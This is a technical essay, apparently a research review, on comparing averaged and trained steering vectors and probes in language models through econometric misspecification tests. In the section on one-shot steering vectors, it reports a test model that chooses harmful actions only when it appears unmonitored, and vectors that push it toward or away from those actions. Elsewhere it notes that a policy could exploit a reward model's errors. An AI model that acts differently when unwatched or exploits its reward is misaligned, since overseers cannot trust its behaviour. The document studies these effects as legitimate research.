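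Hausman's test can also help identify which assumption failed, because the researcher chooses the second estimator to remain reliable when a particular assumption is false. One of Hausman's applications used a survey that followed the same people over several years. The efficient method assumes that each person's permanent traits are noise unrelated to the explanatory variables. The robust method subtracts each person's average from their data, which removes permanent traits even if they are related to those variables. The two results differed enough for Hausman to decisively reject the efficient method's assumption.

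A small gap with a small standard error is little evidence against the assumptions. If the standard error is large, the test had little power and could have missed a serious problem.

With many conditions, economists use Hansen's J-statistic, named after the economist Lars Peter Hansen:

$$J = \min_{\psi}\; n\, g_n(\psi)'\,\hat\Sigma^{-1} g_n(\psi)$$

ψ stands for the unknowns, g_n(ψ) lists how far the sample is from meeting each condition, Σ̂ estimates the noise in those shortfalls, and n is the number of observations. J therefore measures the smallest total violation that any choice of ψ can achieve, relative to noise. A large J is unlikely if all the conditions are true.

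Andrews and colleagues proved that J also measures how much room a researcher has to choose the answer. Suppose two independent methods put a quantity at 10 and 13, each with a standard error of 1. The most precise compromise is 11.5, with a standard error of 0.71. The gap of 3 has a standard error of 1.41, so √J is 3/1.41, or 2.12. Their result is that, if a researcher accepts a standard error up to √(1+τ²) times the smallest possible one, the attainable estimates form the interval

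$$\hat\theta \pm \tau\sqrt{J}\,\hat\sigma$$

where θ̂ is the most precise estimate and σ̂ its standard error. In the example this is 11.5 ± 1.5τ. Accepting 10% more variance allows anything from 11.0 to 12.0. Accepting a standard error of 1, which is τ = 1, allows anything from 10 to 13, and the ends of that range correspond to trusting one method completely. In general the result holds for large samples in which the misspecification is about as big as the sampling error.

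A dishonest researcher can therefore also choose weights to reject any hypothesis at the usual 5% level once √J exceeds 1.96. In the example, a weight of −0.71 on the lower estimate and 1.71 on the higher one gives 15.1 with a standard error of 1.85, which is just enough to reject even 11.5. Andrews and colleagues obtained J-statistics for six of the journal's papers. In four of ten specifications √J was above 1.96, although the conventional J-test rejected only one at the 5% level. They recommend reporting J even when nobody believes the model is exactly right.

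### Other reasons for a gap

The two procedures may have different targets by design, as probes and trained steering vectors do. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports on probes that detect which values a text emphasizes, with a mean F1 score of 0.78 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Across layers 8 to 28 of a Llama model, the absolute cosine similarity between the probe directions and the directions that steer those values averaged only 0.025 to 0.037, and at the layer examined most closely it was no higher than chance. The low similarity alone doesn't show that either direction was misspecified, because detection and steering are different tasks.

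Another possibility is that the target isn't identified, meaning that the data and assumptions allow more than one answer, and more data of the same kind won't narrow the set. In the politeness example, a push v changes the score by g·v, with g = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the task is to find a vector that raises the score by 0.6. Both (1, 0) and (0, 0.75) do this, even though they are at right angles, and neither rests on a false assumption. Theoretical work on steering vectors has found the same kind of ambiguity in language models.

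Requiring the shortest vector would restore a unique answer, (0.36, 0.48), but it is an extra assumption. Using an optimizer that happens to find short vectors adds the same assumption without anyone choosing it. The effect g·v is identified even when v is not, so it makes more sense to compare effects than coordinates.

Noise can also produce a large gap, especially in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Suppose the true mean difference has length 1, activations have 4,000 coordinates, and each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 within a class. With 100 polite and 100 rude replies, the estimated difference has a variance of 0.0002 per coordinate, or 0.8 in total. Two estimates from separate sets of replies would then have a cosine of about 1/1.8, or 0.56, even though they estimate the same vector. With 1,000 replies of each kind, the cosine would be about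 0.93. A cosine of 0.56 between an averaged vector and a trained one is therefore very weak evidence of misspecification with 100 replies of each kind, but much stronger evidence with 1,000.

Optimizers add variation, because two runs with different random starting points or a different order of examples may stop in different places. Stopping too early can also hide a real gap. As Im and Li noted, gradient descent on a standard classifier first moves along the mean difference, so a classifier stopped after a few steps will resemble the mean difference even if the fully trained one wouldn't.

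### Which specification is wrong?

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that some assumption is false. Hausman could go further because the second estimator was known to stay reliable if the suspected assumption failed. In the lognormal example, the median plays that role for someone who wants the typical household's income, and the mean plays it for someone who wants total income. The same gap of 0.65 is therefore evidence against the mean in the first case and against the median in the second.

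*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) shows why it can be a mistake to trust a specification because it was optimized for the final task. The paper considers decisions under uncertainty, such as how to allocate resources when future demand is unknown. One method fits a probability model to past data and then chooses the best decision under that model. Another directly chooses the decision with the lowest average cost on that data. A compromise is to fit the model's parameters so that the resulting decisions would have had low costs.

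When the model is only mildly wrong compared with the noise in the data, fitting it first gives the best decisions on average, because the model smooths out random variation in the sample. The direct method does worst. When the model is badly wrong, the order reverses. If the model's error and the noise are about equally large, either may do better, because the direct method has the least bias and the most variance. Lan and colleagues also identify model errors that have almost no effect on the decision.

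Describing first and optimizing directly loosely correspond to the two ways to specify a target. If the comparison carries over, an averaged vector based on a slightly false assumption could do better than a trained vector when examples are scarce and worse when they are plentiful. You couldn't tell which situation you were in from the size of the gap between the vectors.

### Why agreement proves little

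Suppose nearly every polite reply in a dataset ends with an exclamation mark and almost no rude reply does. Let one coordinate measure politeness and another exclamation marks. Suppose the class means differ by (0.2, 1), with equal and independent noise on both coordinates. The mean difference and the Fisher discriminant both point along (0.2, 1). A vector trained to reproduce the polite replies, including their exclamation marks, may well point the same way.

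All three procedures now agree on a direction that is 79° away from politeness. When this direction is used as a probe, a rude reply with an exclamation mark, at (0, 1), scores 1, while a polite reply without one, at (0.2, 0), scores 0.04. Splitting the data in half wouldn't reveal the problem, because both halves contain the same spurious cue.

Andrews and colleagues distinguish statistical from econometric misspecification. A model is statistically misspecified if no parameter value can make it fit the distribution of the data. It is econometrically misspecified if it is wrong about how the data relate to the quantity of interest. Every statistically misspecified model is also econometrically misspecified, but a model can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about the quantity of interest. In one of their examples, people who would respond unusually strongly to a treatment receive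 none of it. The data can look just as they would under random assignment, so no analysis of those data will recover the average effect.

A J-statistic can detect only statistical misspecification. In *A cautionary note on tests for overidentifying restrictions*, Parente and Santos Silva (2011) argue that such tests give little information about whether instruments, the variables economists use to isolate a causal effect, are valid or identify the quantity of interest. If every instrument is biased in the same way, the estimates will agree. Sueishi (2023) showed that, for small departures from an over-identified model, correct specification is neither necessary nor sufficient for an estimate to be free of bias in large samples.

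Reward models have a similar weakness. To infer what people value from what they choose, researchers usually assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning they are more likely to choose the better of two responses but don't always do so. Dragan (2023), in *Optimized Misalignment*, calls this assumption useful but completely wrong. Dragan's group found theoretically that even a very small error in the wrong part of the model of human choice can cause a catastrophic error in the learned reward. They also found a condition under which a better model of people guarantees a better reward model, though Dragan thinks real behaviour probably only comes close to meeting it. A reward model could therefore predict people's recorded choices very well and still be wrong about what they value, and a policy trained on it might exploit the error.

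Steinhardt describes a milder version, in which a model infers tastes in drinks from purchases but has no data on the weather. The model may fit the purchases but infer the wrong tastes, because it attributes a liking for cold drinks to some other variable that rises and falls with the temperature.

How much can a correct description add to the credibility of an optimized estimate? Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2018), in *On the Informativeness of Descriptive Statistics for Structural Estimates*, derived a formula for economic models. Their measure, Δ, is the share of the estimate's sampling variation that the descriptive statistics explain. If a reader accepts that the model describes those statistics correctly, the largest possible bias in the estimate, for a given amount of misspecification, shrinks by a factor of

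$$\sqrt{1-\Delta}$$

The largest possible bias falls by half when Δ is 0.75 but by only 10% when Δ is 0.19, because in the second case the estimate depends mostly on features of the data that the description leaves out. Nobody seems to have calculated Δ for a steering vector or a soft prompt, but by the same reasoning, a good description probably gives only limited support to an optimized specification that uses information the description omits.

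### Where the analogy with econometrics is loose

Economists usually start with two estimators and a proof that both converge on the same quantity if the model is correct. There is no such proof for a mean difference and a trained steering vector in a real language model. A written instruction and a soft prompt don't even have parameters in common. Each comparison therefore needs its own argument that the results should agree if the assumptions hold.

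The statistical theory is also less helpful. Hausman's variance formula requires an efficient estimator, and the standard results on J require a well-behaved minimum and samples that behave like random draws. Neural network training can end at many different minima, and a researcher or another model often writes the examples for the purpose. A p-value that treats them as random draws would have little meaning.

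Andrews, Chen and Tecchio restrict their analysis to quantities that remain well defined when the model is wrong, such as the average effect of a policy. Politeness has no comparable definition, and people who agree on every fact about a reply may still disagree about whether it is polite.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations for a gap predict different results in further tests:

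| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or an unfinished search | Repeat each procedure on separate halves of the data and with new random seeds; train for longer | Repeats of one procedure differ from each other about as much as the two procedures do, or the gap closes with more training |
| Target not identified | Compare effects on held-out inputs | Parameters differ and effects match |
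| Different aims | Try both specifications at both jobs, with equal side effects | Each does better at its own job |
| False assumption | Change the suspected cue, then use a standard independent of both procedures | One or both fail when the cue changes, or fall short of the independent standard |

Running the same procedure on two halves of the data shows how much agreement to expect from that procedure. If the two halves produce averaged vectors with a cosine of 0.56, and repeats of the training procedure agree no better, a cosine of 0.5 between an averaged vector and a trained one is unremarkable. Each half has less data than the full set, so this baseline slightly underestimates the agreement to expect. Retraining with a new seed measures only the variation from the optimizer, so it can't replace retraining on new examples.

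Comparisons of steering vectors also need equal side effects, or a vector can win simply by pushing harder. Sadeghi and Becker measure the side effect on a set N of unrelated sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here p₀ is the model's next-token prediction without steering, and p_T is its prediction with steering. They adjust the strength of each direction until K reaches the same small value, then compare the effects on the target behaviour. They acknowledge that directions with equal effects on unrelated text may still disturb the task by different amounts.

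The test data must also be new to the optimizer, since the direction a search finds will usually look good on the data that guided it. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on one held-out set and tested it on another. They counted it as a real improvement over the mean difference only if it steered at least 10% more strongly and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero. Even a gain on new data can depend on the choice of texts. For sentiment, a direction between the discriminant and the mean difference steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they matched the texts used for probing and steering.

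Ordinary held-out examples won't expose a cue they share with the training data. Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred value by how well it predicts in a wide variety of situations, including those that an intervention would create. For the politeness vectors, that means testing rude replies with exclamation marks and polite replies without them. If the averaged vector fails and the trained one doesn't, we have good reason to think the average is misspecified. If both fail, their earlier agreement came from the shared cue.

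A researcher needs a third standard to find out which specification is closer to the target. People who had no part in writing the examples or scoring the training data could rate replies from both versions without knowing which was which. A judge model is less independent if it was trained on similar ratings, because it may also give higher scores to replies with exclamation marks. If careful raters consistently split into two groups, the researcher may have the lognormal problem again, with two reasonable targets under one name.

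## Directions that detect a concept and directions that change behaviour

Researchers often fit a probe to recognize a concept and then add the same direction to the model's activations, hoping to produce the concept. That works only if the best direction for recognizing the concept is also a good one for producing it. This approach failed in the two-coordinate example, but it might work better in real models.

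### Comparing the two at equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. In each model they tried the directions given by 13 values of λ, plus the mean difference, which the directions approach as λ grows. Because activation scales vary widely between models, they give λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the probe separated true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. The steering effect was the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probe was applied to Yelp reviews. The steering test gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the shift from words like "terrible"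 to words like "great". They compared all directions at the same side effect on 200 unrelated sentences.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection peaked near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering peaked between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference hardly detected either concept (0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment), but adding it still changed the model's behaviour.

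The choice of direction mattered more for one concept than for the other. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the effect of the mean difference. The "best direction" is the one that steered most strongly on one half of the held-out data, and its score comes from the other half. With matched texts, the probe and the steering test use the same wording.

| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best direction, original texts | Best direction, matched texts |
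|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With the original texts, a good truthfulness probe was a poor steering vector, and no direction in the family clearly steered better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and intermediate directions steered better. These directions were fitted on up to 120 words of each review, but the steering prompts contained only 24 words and a fixed ending. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted the directions on the steering prompts instead, most of this difference from truthfulness disappeared. The direction at λ = τ was then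 a weak steering vector in Llama and Qwen and a mediocre one in Gemma, and only Qwen kept a clear gain from an intermediate direction.

The ratio of 1.87 for Gemma is misleading because it is large mainly due to a smaller denominator. Matching the truthfulness texts meant dropping an instruction from the steering prompt, and without that instruction the mean difference had only about a third of its former effect. This row also shows a limit of the main finding, since steering still peaked closer to the mean difference than detection did, but the mean difference itself steered less well than the direction at λ = τ.

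Sadeghi and Becker's simple prediction, which counts only the part of a push along the mean difference, explains much of why the probe steers so weakly. Directions at the probe end of the family had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. They disturbed unrelated text a little less, so the budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, but this wasn't nearly enough to make up for the low cosine. The prediction put the steering peak in the right place in all six cases. It predicted too little steering for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so some of the push at right angles to the mean difference must also have helped there, as the push on y did in the politeness example.

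The separation also held across layers. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with fewer values of λ. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. In four of the 59, the best ranges for detection and steering overlapped. It is much less clear whether an intermediate direction outperforms the mean difference. For truthfulness, it didn't at the main layers but did at several others.

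### Moving directions between models

Probes and steering vectors also transfer between models differently, which is another reason to treat them as different kinds of object. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps that predict one model's activations from another's on neutral text. A steering vector δ is a displacement, so they mapped it from model A to model B as M_{A→B}δ. A probe w scores activations, so using A's probe on B means first mapping B's activations into A's space, which is equivalent to using the probe M_{B→A}ᵀw on B directly.

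A direction can lose almost all its effect if it is transferred between models by the wrong rule. Gemma's mean difference, transferred to Llama and Qwen as a displacement, had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences. When the same vector was transferred as a probe, it had almost no effect, and for truthfulness it pushed slightly the wrong way.

Probes transferred better than mean differences when each was transferred under its proper rule. Probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, while mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The mean difference lost more in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because AUROC can't go above 1 and a probe near that limit can get noticeably worse without losing much of it. When measured by the separation between the classes in standard deviations, probes kept 65% to 79%,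 and the mean difference lost more in only 9 of 12 comparisons. Nine comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering.

### Good detectors that don't control anything

A mean difference can also push behaviour in the wrong direction. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a logistic classifier perfectly separated the activations for the two kinds of question. Adding the mean difference between the two sets of activations made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. It should have refused more often if a direction that detects invented things also controlled the response to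 them.

They report an AUROC of 1.000 for the mean difference, but they describe getting that figure from a logistic classifier trained on the same activations. It shows that some direction separates the sets. The mean difference may not be that direction, as Gemma 3's results for truthfulness illustrate.

Galeone and colleagues built the direction they used to control refusals from the model's vocabulary. The model's last step compares the activation with one row of numbers per token, and pushing the activation along a row makes that token more likely. They averaged the rows for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", which often begin refusals, and subtracted the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". This is also a descriptive specification, because they made it from a list of words rather than by searching for the best vector. They built a second detector the same way, contrasting cautious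 openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "Paris".

The cosine between this second detector and the refusal direction was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and in Gemma 2 2B it was the same to three decimal places before and after instruction tuning. Galeone and colleagues think this consistency reflects something general about language models, but it may only reflect words that the two directions share. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If all the rows had the same length and were at right angles to one another, these three words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Real rows don't meet those conditions exactly, but a small positive cosine that recurs across models is roughly what the shared words would produce.

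Galeone and colleagues rejected the idea that the cosine between a detector and a control direction predicts whether a behaviour can be steered, because the cosine was low both for a behaviour that was easy to steer and for one that wasn't. The easy one, their comparison case, was Gemma's habit of wrapping JSON, a data format, in the marks that set off a block of code. Subtracting the row for the code mark from the row for an opening brace gave a direction that detected the habit, and adding that direction removed the marks from every answer. A direction averaged from activations with and without the marks was nearly at right angles to it, so the cosine was low even though the steering worked.

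They also point out that there is no single detector to measure the angle from. Their two detectors for invented things had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. The cases differed instead in how well the control direction worked as a detector. The JSON direction was almost perfect, but the refusal direction separated invented from real things with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Finding this out takes an experiment on each behaviour.

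The study is small, with 20 to 55 questions in most conditions, and it covers only one behaviour that resists control in detail. Its largest model, with 9 billion parameters, barely responded to the steering. As a partial remedy, the researchers rotated the vocabulary-based detector 15° towards the refusal direction. This raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented things and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one wrongful refusal in 55 real questions. But on those questions they compared the rotated detector only with no steering. In an earlier trial with 20 invented things, the unrotated detector did almost as well as the rotated one (85% against 90%).

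The mean difference may have failed because it was an average over questions about invented things, not over refusals. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for "unknown" from each model's own behaviour on 4,000 trivia questions, by comparing questions it never got right in six attempts with questions it got right at least once. Abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the "unknown" class. Adding that mean difference increased abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept giving the same wrong answer. The probe for "unknown" did about as well in Qwen and Gemma, so a direction trained to detect a concept can sometimes also change behaviour. The two studies used different models and questions, but it isn't surprising that an average over abstentions is better at producing them.

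Sometimes neither direction corrects a model's errors. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a Llama model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. Probes and mean differences pointed in clearly different directions but classified three types of error about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. None of 29 ways of steering, including both kinds of vector, corrected the errors. Liu argues that the signal overlaps with what the model needs to answer at all. Consistent with this, erasing the mean-difference direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions did no harm. However, the detector was weak, identifying this type of error with 71.6% accuracy when always giving the more common answer would have scored 66.7%.

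*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which vectors made models perform a task with over 90% accuracy, but translating those vectors into the model's own vocabulary gave incoherent words. In half of the ten cases examined most closely, a small nonlinear network could still decode the answer, so "not decodable" partly reflects the choice of decoder.

### A benchmark where the average detects just as well

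The largest comparison, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict Sadeghi and Becker about detection. It tested 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, had 144 training examples, half of them replies that another model had written to include the concept. The detection test used new replies, including difficult ones that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a judge model scored replies to ordinary instructions from 0 to 2 on each of three measures: the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that fails on any of them scores badly.

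| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Vector trained only to make the example replies likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The first three methods did not differ significantly at detection, but their steering scores differed more than fivefold. In one comparison with sparse dictionaries, choosing entries by how well they detected the concept raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The strong result for the vector trained on both tasks suggests that detection and steering don't have to conflict much. The vector trained only on the example replies came last at steering, so training for an effect did not guarantee one. A prompt had the highest steering score, 0.894.

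In these studies, the mean difference tends to steer better than a probe, but the results differ on whether it detects a concept as well as a probe does. This may be because the studies read activations at different tokens. Sadeghi and Becker used only the last token of each text, while Wu and colleagues averaged over all tokens to build the mean difference, scored every token of a new reply, and pooled the scores. They describe the pooling as a maximum in their methods section and as an average in their results section. Pooling might help the mean difference more than the probe, because some of the noise that a probe subtracts would average out over a long reply.

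Sadeghi and Becker tested pooling only with directions fitted at the last token, whereas Wu and colleagues fitted theirs on all token positions. When Sadeghi and Becker took the maximum score over all tokens, AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.10, which shows that a direction fitted at one position works less well at others. They also compared only the best detector under each method, so their test can't show whether pooling narrows the gap between the mean difference and better detectors.

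Other evidence suggests that pooling is at most part of the answer. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also read the last token, across six models and six datasets. At the best layer, a carefully regularized logistic probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the mean difference, while a probe with a fixed penalty was less than 1 point more accurate. So even without pooling, the mean difference can look nearly as good as a probe if the probe is poorly tuned. The mean difference was also more stable than the tuned probe when Gao and colleagues removed a fifth of the training examples.

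The concepts in AxBench may also have been easier to spot. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so most of the concepts must have been visible in the vocabulary of the replies. The probe also learned from labels on single tokens, which are noisy because every "the" in a reply about the bridge counts as an example of the bridge. Measuring how much each of these factors matters would require fitting both directions at the last token and on all tokens, using the same texts and equally careful tuning.

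Gao and colleagues report a 100% success rate for steering in all eight of their main tests, but they counted steering as successful when the probe's own score reached a target, and they had calculated the strength of the push to reach that target. A vector could therefore pass without changing a word of the model's output. They separately had a judge model rate the sentiment of steered text, but not of text steered with the mean difference.

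### When the dataset is to blame

Most of these gaps are what we would expect if the two directions estimate different quantities. A probe gives weight to anything that helps it cancel noise, even if later layers don't respond to it. Sadeghi and Becker computed both directions from the same examples, and the directions still differed with matched texts and under almost every change of layer, so cleaner data probably wouldn't remove the gap. A low cosine between a probe and a mean difference, or a mean difference that detects poorly, is therefore weak evidence that the examples are confounded. The mistake is usually to assume that a direction that detects a concept well will also steer the model's behaviour.

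Gemma's mean difference may need a different explanation, since most of its length seems to lie along directions that neither detect the concept nor steer behaviour. If activations vary enormously along a few directions, chance alone will produce a large gap between the averages there. Computing the mean difference on separate halves of the data would help to reveal such an estimation problem.

Confounding becomes the better explanation when the vector encodes something the examples shared by accident. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this problem for ten AxBench concepts by drawing about 90% of the training examples from a single cluster of topics. Their steering vector, the mean activation for one concept minus the mean over all concepts, then had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering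 score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583. They also recovered most of the loss without topic labels, by keeping only the part of the vector in directions where the target concept's activations stood out from those of the other concepts.

The recovery shows that the dataset was the cause. Comparing the averaged vector with a probe might not have shown this, because the probe could have learned the topic from the same lopsided examples.

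Labels can cause the same problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradiction items, the models almost always output "contradiction" when they were right and "entailment" when they were wrong. The mean difference between successes and failures therefore mostly captures a preference for one label. A direction from principal component analysis, which finds the line of greatest variation, had the same flaw, and steering with it cut accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

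A swap test can distinguish confounding from a difference in aims. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes one for robots that follow written instructions. Suppose a probe estimates the height of the object that the robot has been told to pick up, and in the training data that object is usually a red mug. The probe may have learned to track red mugs instead. Changing the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl", without retraining the probe, tests for this. If the probe fails, the training examples didn't distinguish the target object from red mugs, and any vector averaged from them is suspect too. If it passes, only an intervention can show whether the robot uses that signal to decide what to do.

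## Averaged and trained steering vectors

Training a steering vector can help a lot or hardly at all. In the AxBench comparison, one trained vector steered more than twice as well as the mean difference, while another barely steered. In other experiments, some averaged and trained vectors pointed in unrelated directions but had similar effects. How researchers build the vectors partly explains these results.

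### How researchers build them

The two sets of activations needed for averaging can come from a model's own answers or from written templates. To build vectors that make a model acknowledge a planted hint, Nguyen and colleagues first had each model answer several hundred questions. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and the researchers subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. For a second version, they wrote template sentences that either acknowledged the hint or ignored it, and averaged the activations on those. The template version needs no judge, and its supply of examples doesn't depend on how often the model mentions the hint. In one setting, only 41 of the model's own answers mentioned the hint and 242 didn't.

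Training replaces the two sets with a loss. Given a prompt x and a target reply y, the simplest loss is

$$L(v) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, v)$$

where p is the frozen model's prediction when v is added to its activations at a chosen layer. The gradient is

$$\nabla_v L = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} J_t^{\top}(e_t - p_t)$$

Here p_t lists the predicted probability of every token, and e_t is 1 for the target token and 0 for the rest. J_t is the Jacobian, which gives how much each token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) changes per unit change in each coordinate of v. The gradient therefore combines the difference between each prediction and its target with the effect of v on the logits through the later layers.

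In the politeness example, suppose the next token is either polite or rude, and adding v raises the polite token's logit relative to the rude one's by g·v, with g = (0.6, 0.8). The polite token starts at a probability of 0.2, so the loss is 1.61. The gradient is −(1 − 0.2)g, or (−0.48, −0.64). With a step size of 1, v moves from zero to (0.48, 0.64), which raises the probability to 0.36 and lowers the loss to 1.03. The next step has the same direction but is shorter, because the probability is now 0.64 short of 1, and it raises the probability to 0.51.

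The loss never reaches zero, so v would keep growing along g without a limit. Nguyen and colleagues capped training at 20 steps and the length of v at 5. Every step is a multiple of g, so training doesn't change any part of the starting vector that is perpendicular to g. If v starts at (0.4, −0.3) instead of zero, the first step takes it to (0.88, 0.34), which differs from the vector reached from zero but gives exactly the same probability.

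Preference losses use two replies to the same prompt, a wanted one y⁺ and an unwanted one y⁻. A common form is

$$-\log s\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x,v)}{p(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x,v)}{p(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where s is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. A vector that makes both replies more likely by the same factor gains nothing, so there is less reward for learning what the two replies have in common, such as their topic. BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization) uses this kind of loss and also trains the vector to favour the unwanted reply when subtracted. RePS (reference-free preference steering) drops the comparison with the unsteered model.

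Training can also work when there is almost nothing to average. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) trained each vector on a single example by raising the probability of one reply, lowering the probability of another, or both. Their motivating case was a model that misbehaves on rare inputs nobody has found yet, so there is no way to collect a set of bad replies.

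One test model chooses harmful actions only when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring it. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, the blog post that accompanies the paper, reports on vectors each trained on a single prompt where this model behaved well. Adding the best of these vectors turned 93% of the benign choices into harmful ones, and subtracting it turned 83% of the harmful choices into benign ones. The creators of the test model had tried averaging under the same restriction, and their vector led to harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it. However, the results for the trained vectors varied a lot with the choice of training example.

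### Four vectors for one behaviour

Nguyen and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing the two averaged vectors against two trained ones. They added hints pointing to a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions from BBH, GPQA and MMLU. Each hint was a remark attributed to a Stanford professor, a block of metadata, a way to fool the grader or an unethical insider tip. The first trained vector was trained to elicit replies that acknowledged the particular hint. The second was trained to elicit the same text for every hint, in which the model resolves to consider the hints in the problem. They scaled all four vectors to the same length and added them at the same layer.

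The gains of 24 to 28 percentage points on MMLU came from the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, with the professor's remark as the hint. With about 160 questions, the 90% interval around each gain is roughly ±7 points, so the experiment could have missed modest differences between the methods. The same model gained only about 10 points on BBH. Gemma-3 4B gained almost nothing on any collection, and Qwen-3.5 9B gained almost nothing on BBH or MMLU.

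On GPQA, the researchers tried every hint. The changes for the vector averaged from the models' own answers, in percentage points, were:

| Hint | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | +2 | +5 | +6 |
| Metadata | −7 | −2 | +4 |
| Grader | +2 | +6 | +1 |
| Insider tip | −1 | −4 | +18 |

For the two smaller models, the construction methods agree mostly because none of them worked. The evidence that the vectors are interchangeable therefore comes from one model and mainly from one collection. The near-zero cosines come from GPQA, so they don't establish that the study's strongest vectors were also nearly orthogonal.

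On MMLU, steering made the model more likely to mention the hint when it chose the hinted answer. The share of these answers that didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. The model chose the hinted answer about as often as before (32% without steering and 35% with it), so the gain didn't come mainly from relying on the hint more. Accuracy fell by 7 points. On GPQA, the added mentions were mostly in answers that hadn't followed the hint, where mentioning it may not make the reasoning any more honest.

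The flips show the same pattern. On MMLU, steering added an acknowledgment to 29% of answers and removed one from 3%, while on GPQA it added one to 22% and removed one from 16%. The GPQA result looks a lot like a disturbance that happened to add slightly more acknowledgments than it removed. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control, but Nguyen and colleagues don't list one among their experiments. If many unrelated vectors also increased Gemma-3 12B's acknowledgments on MMLU, the agreement among the four methods would be less interesting.

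A vector's effect also depended much more on the collection the researchers applied it to than on the one they built it from. Across the three collections, the effect of a borrowed vector correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the collection's own vector, or at about 0.75 after the researchers removed measurement noise that the two figures shared. The BBH vector worked on MMLU even though its cosine with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. However, the two vectors came from layers 3 and 10, and the same feature could easily point in different directions at different layers.

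### Why unrelated directions can have the same effect

If later layers ignore part of what someone adds, many different vectors will be equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a proof. For a small push of strength α, the change in the model's logits is approximately αJv. Suppose some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Then

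$$J(v+v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

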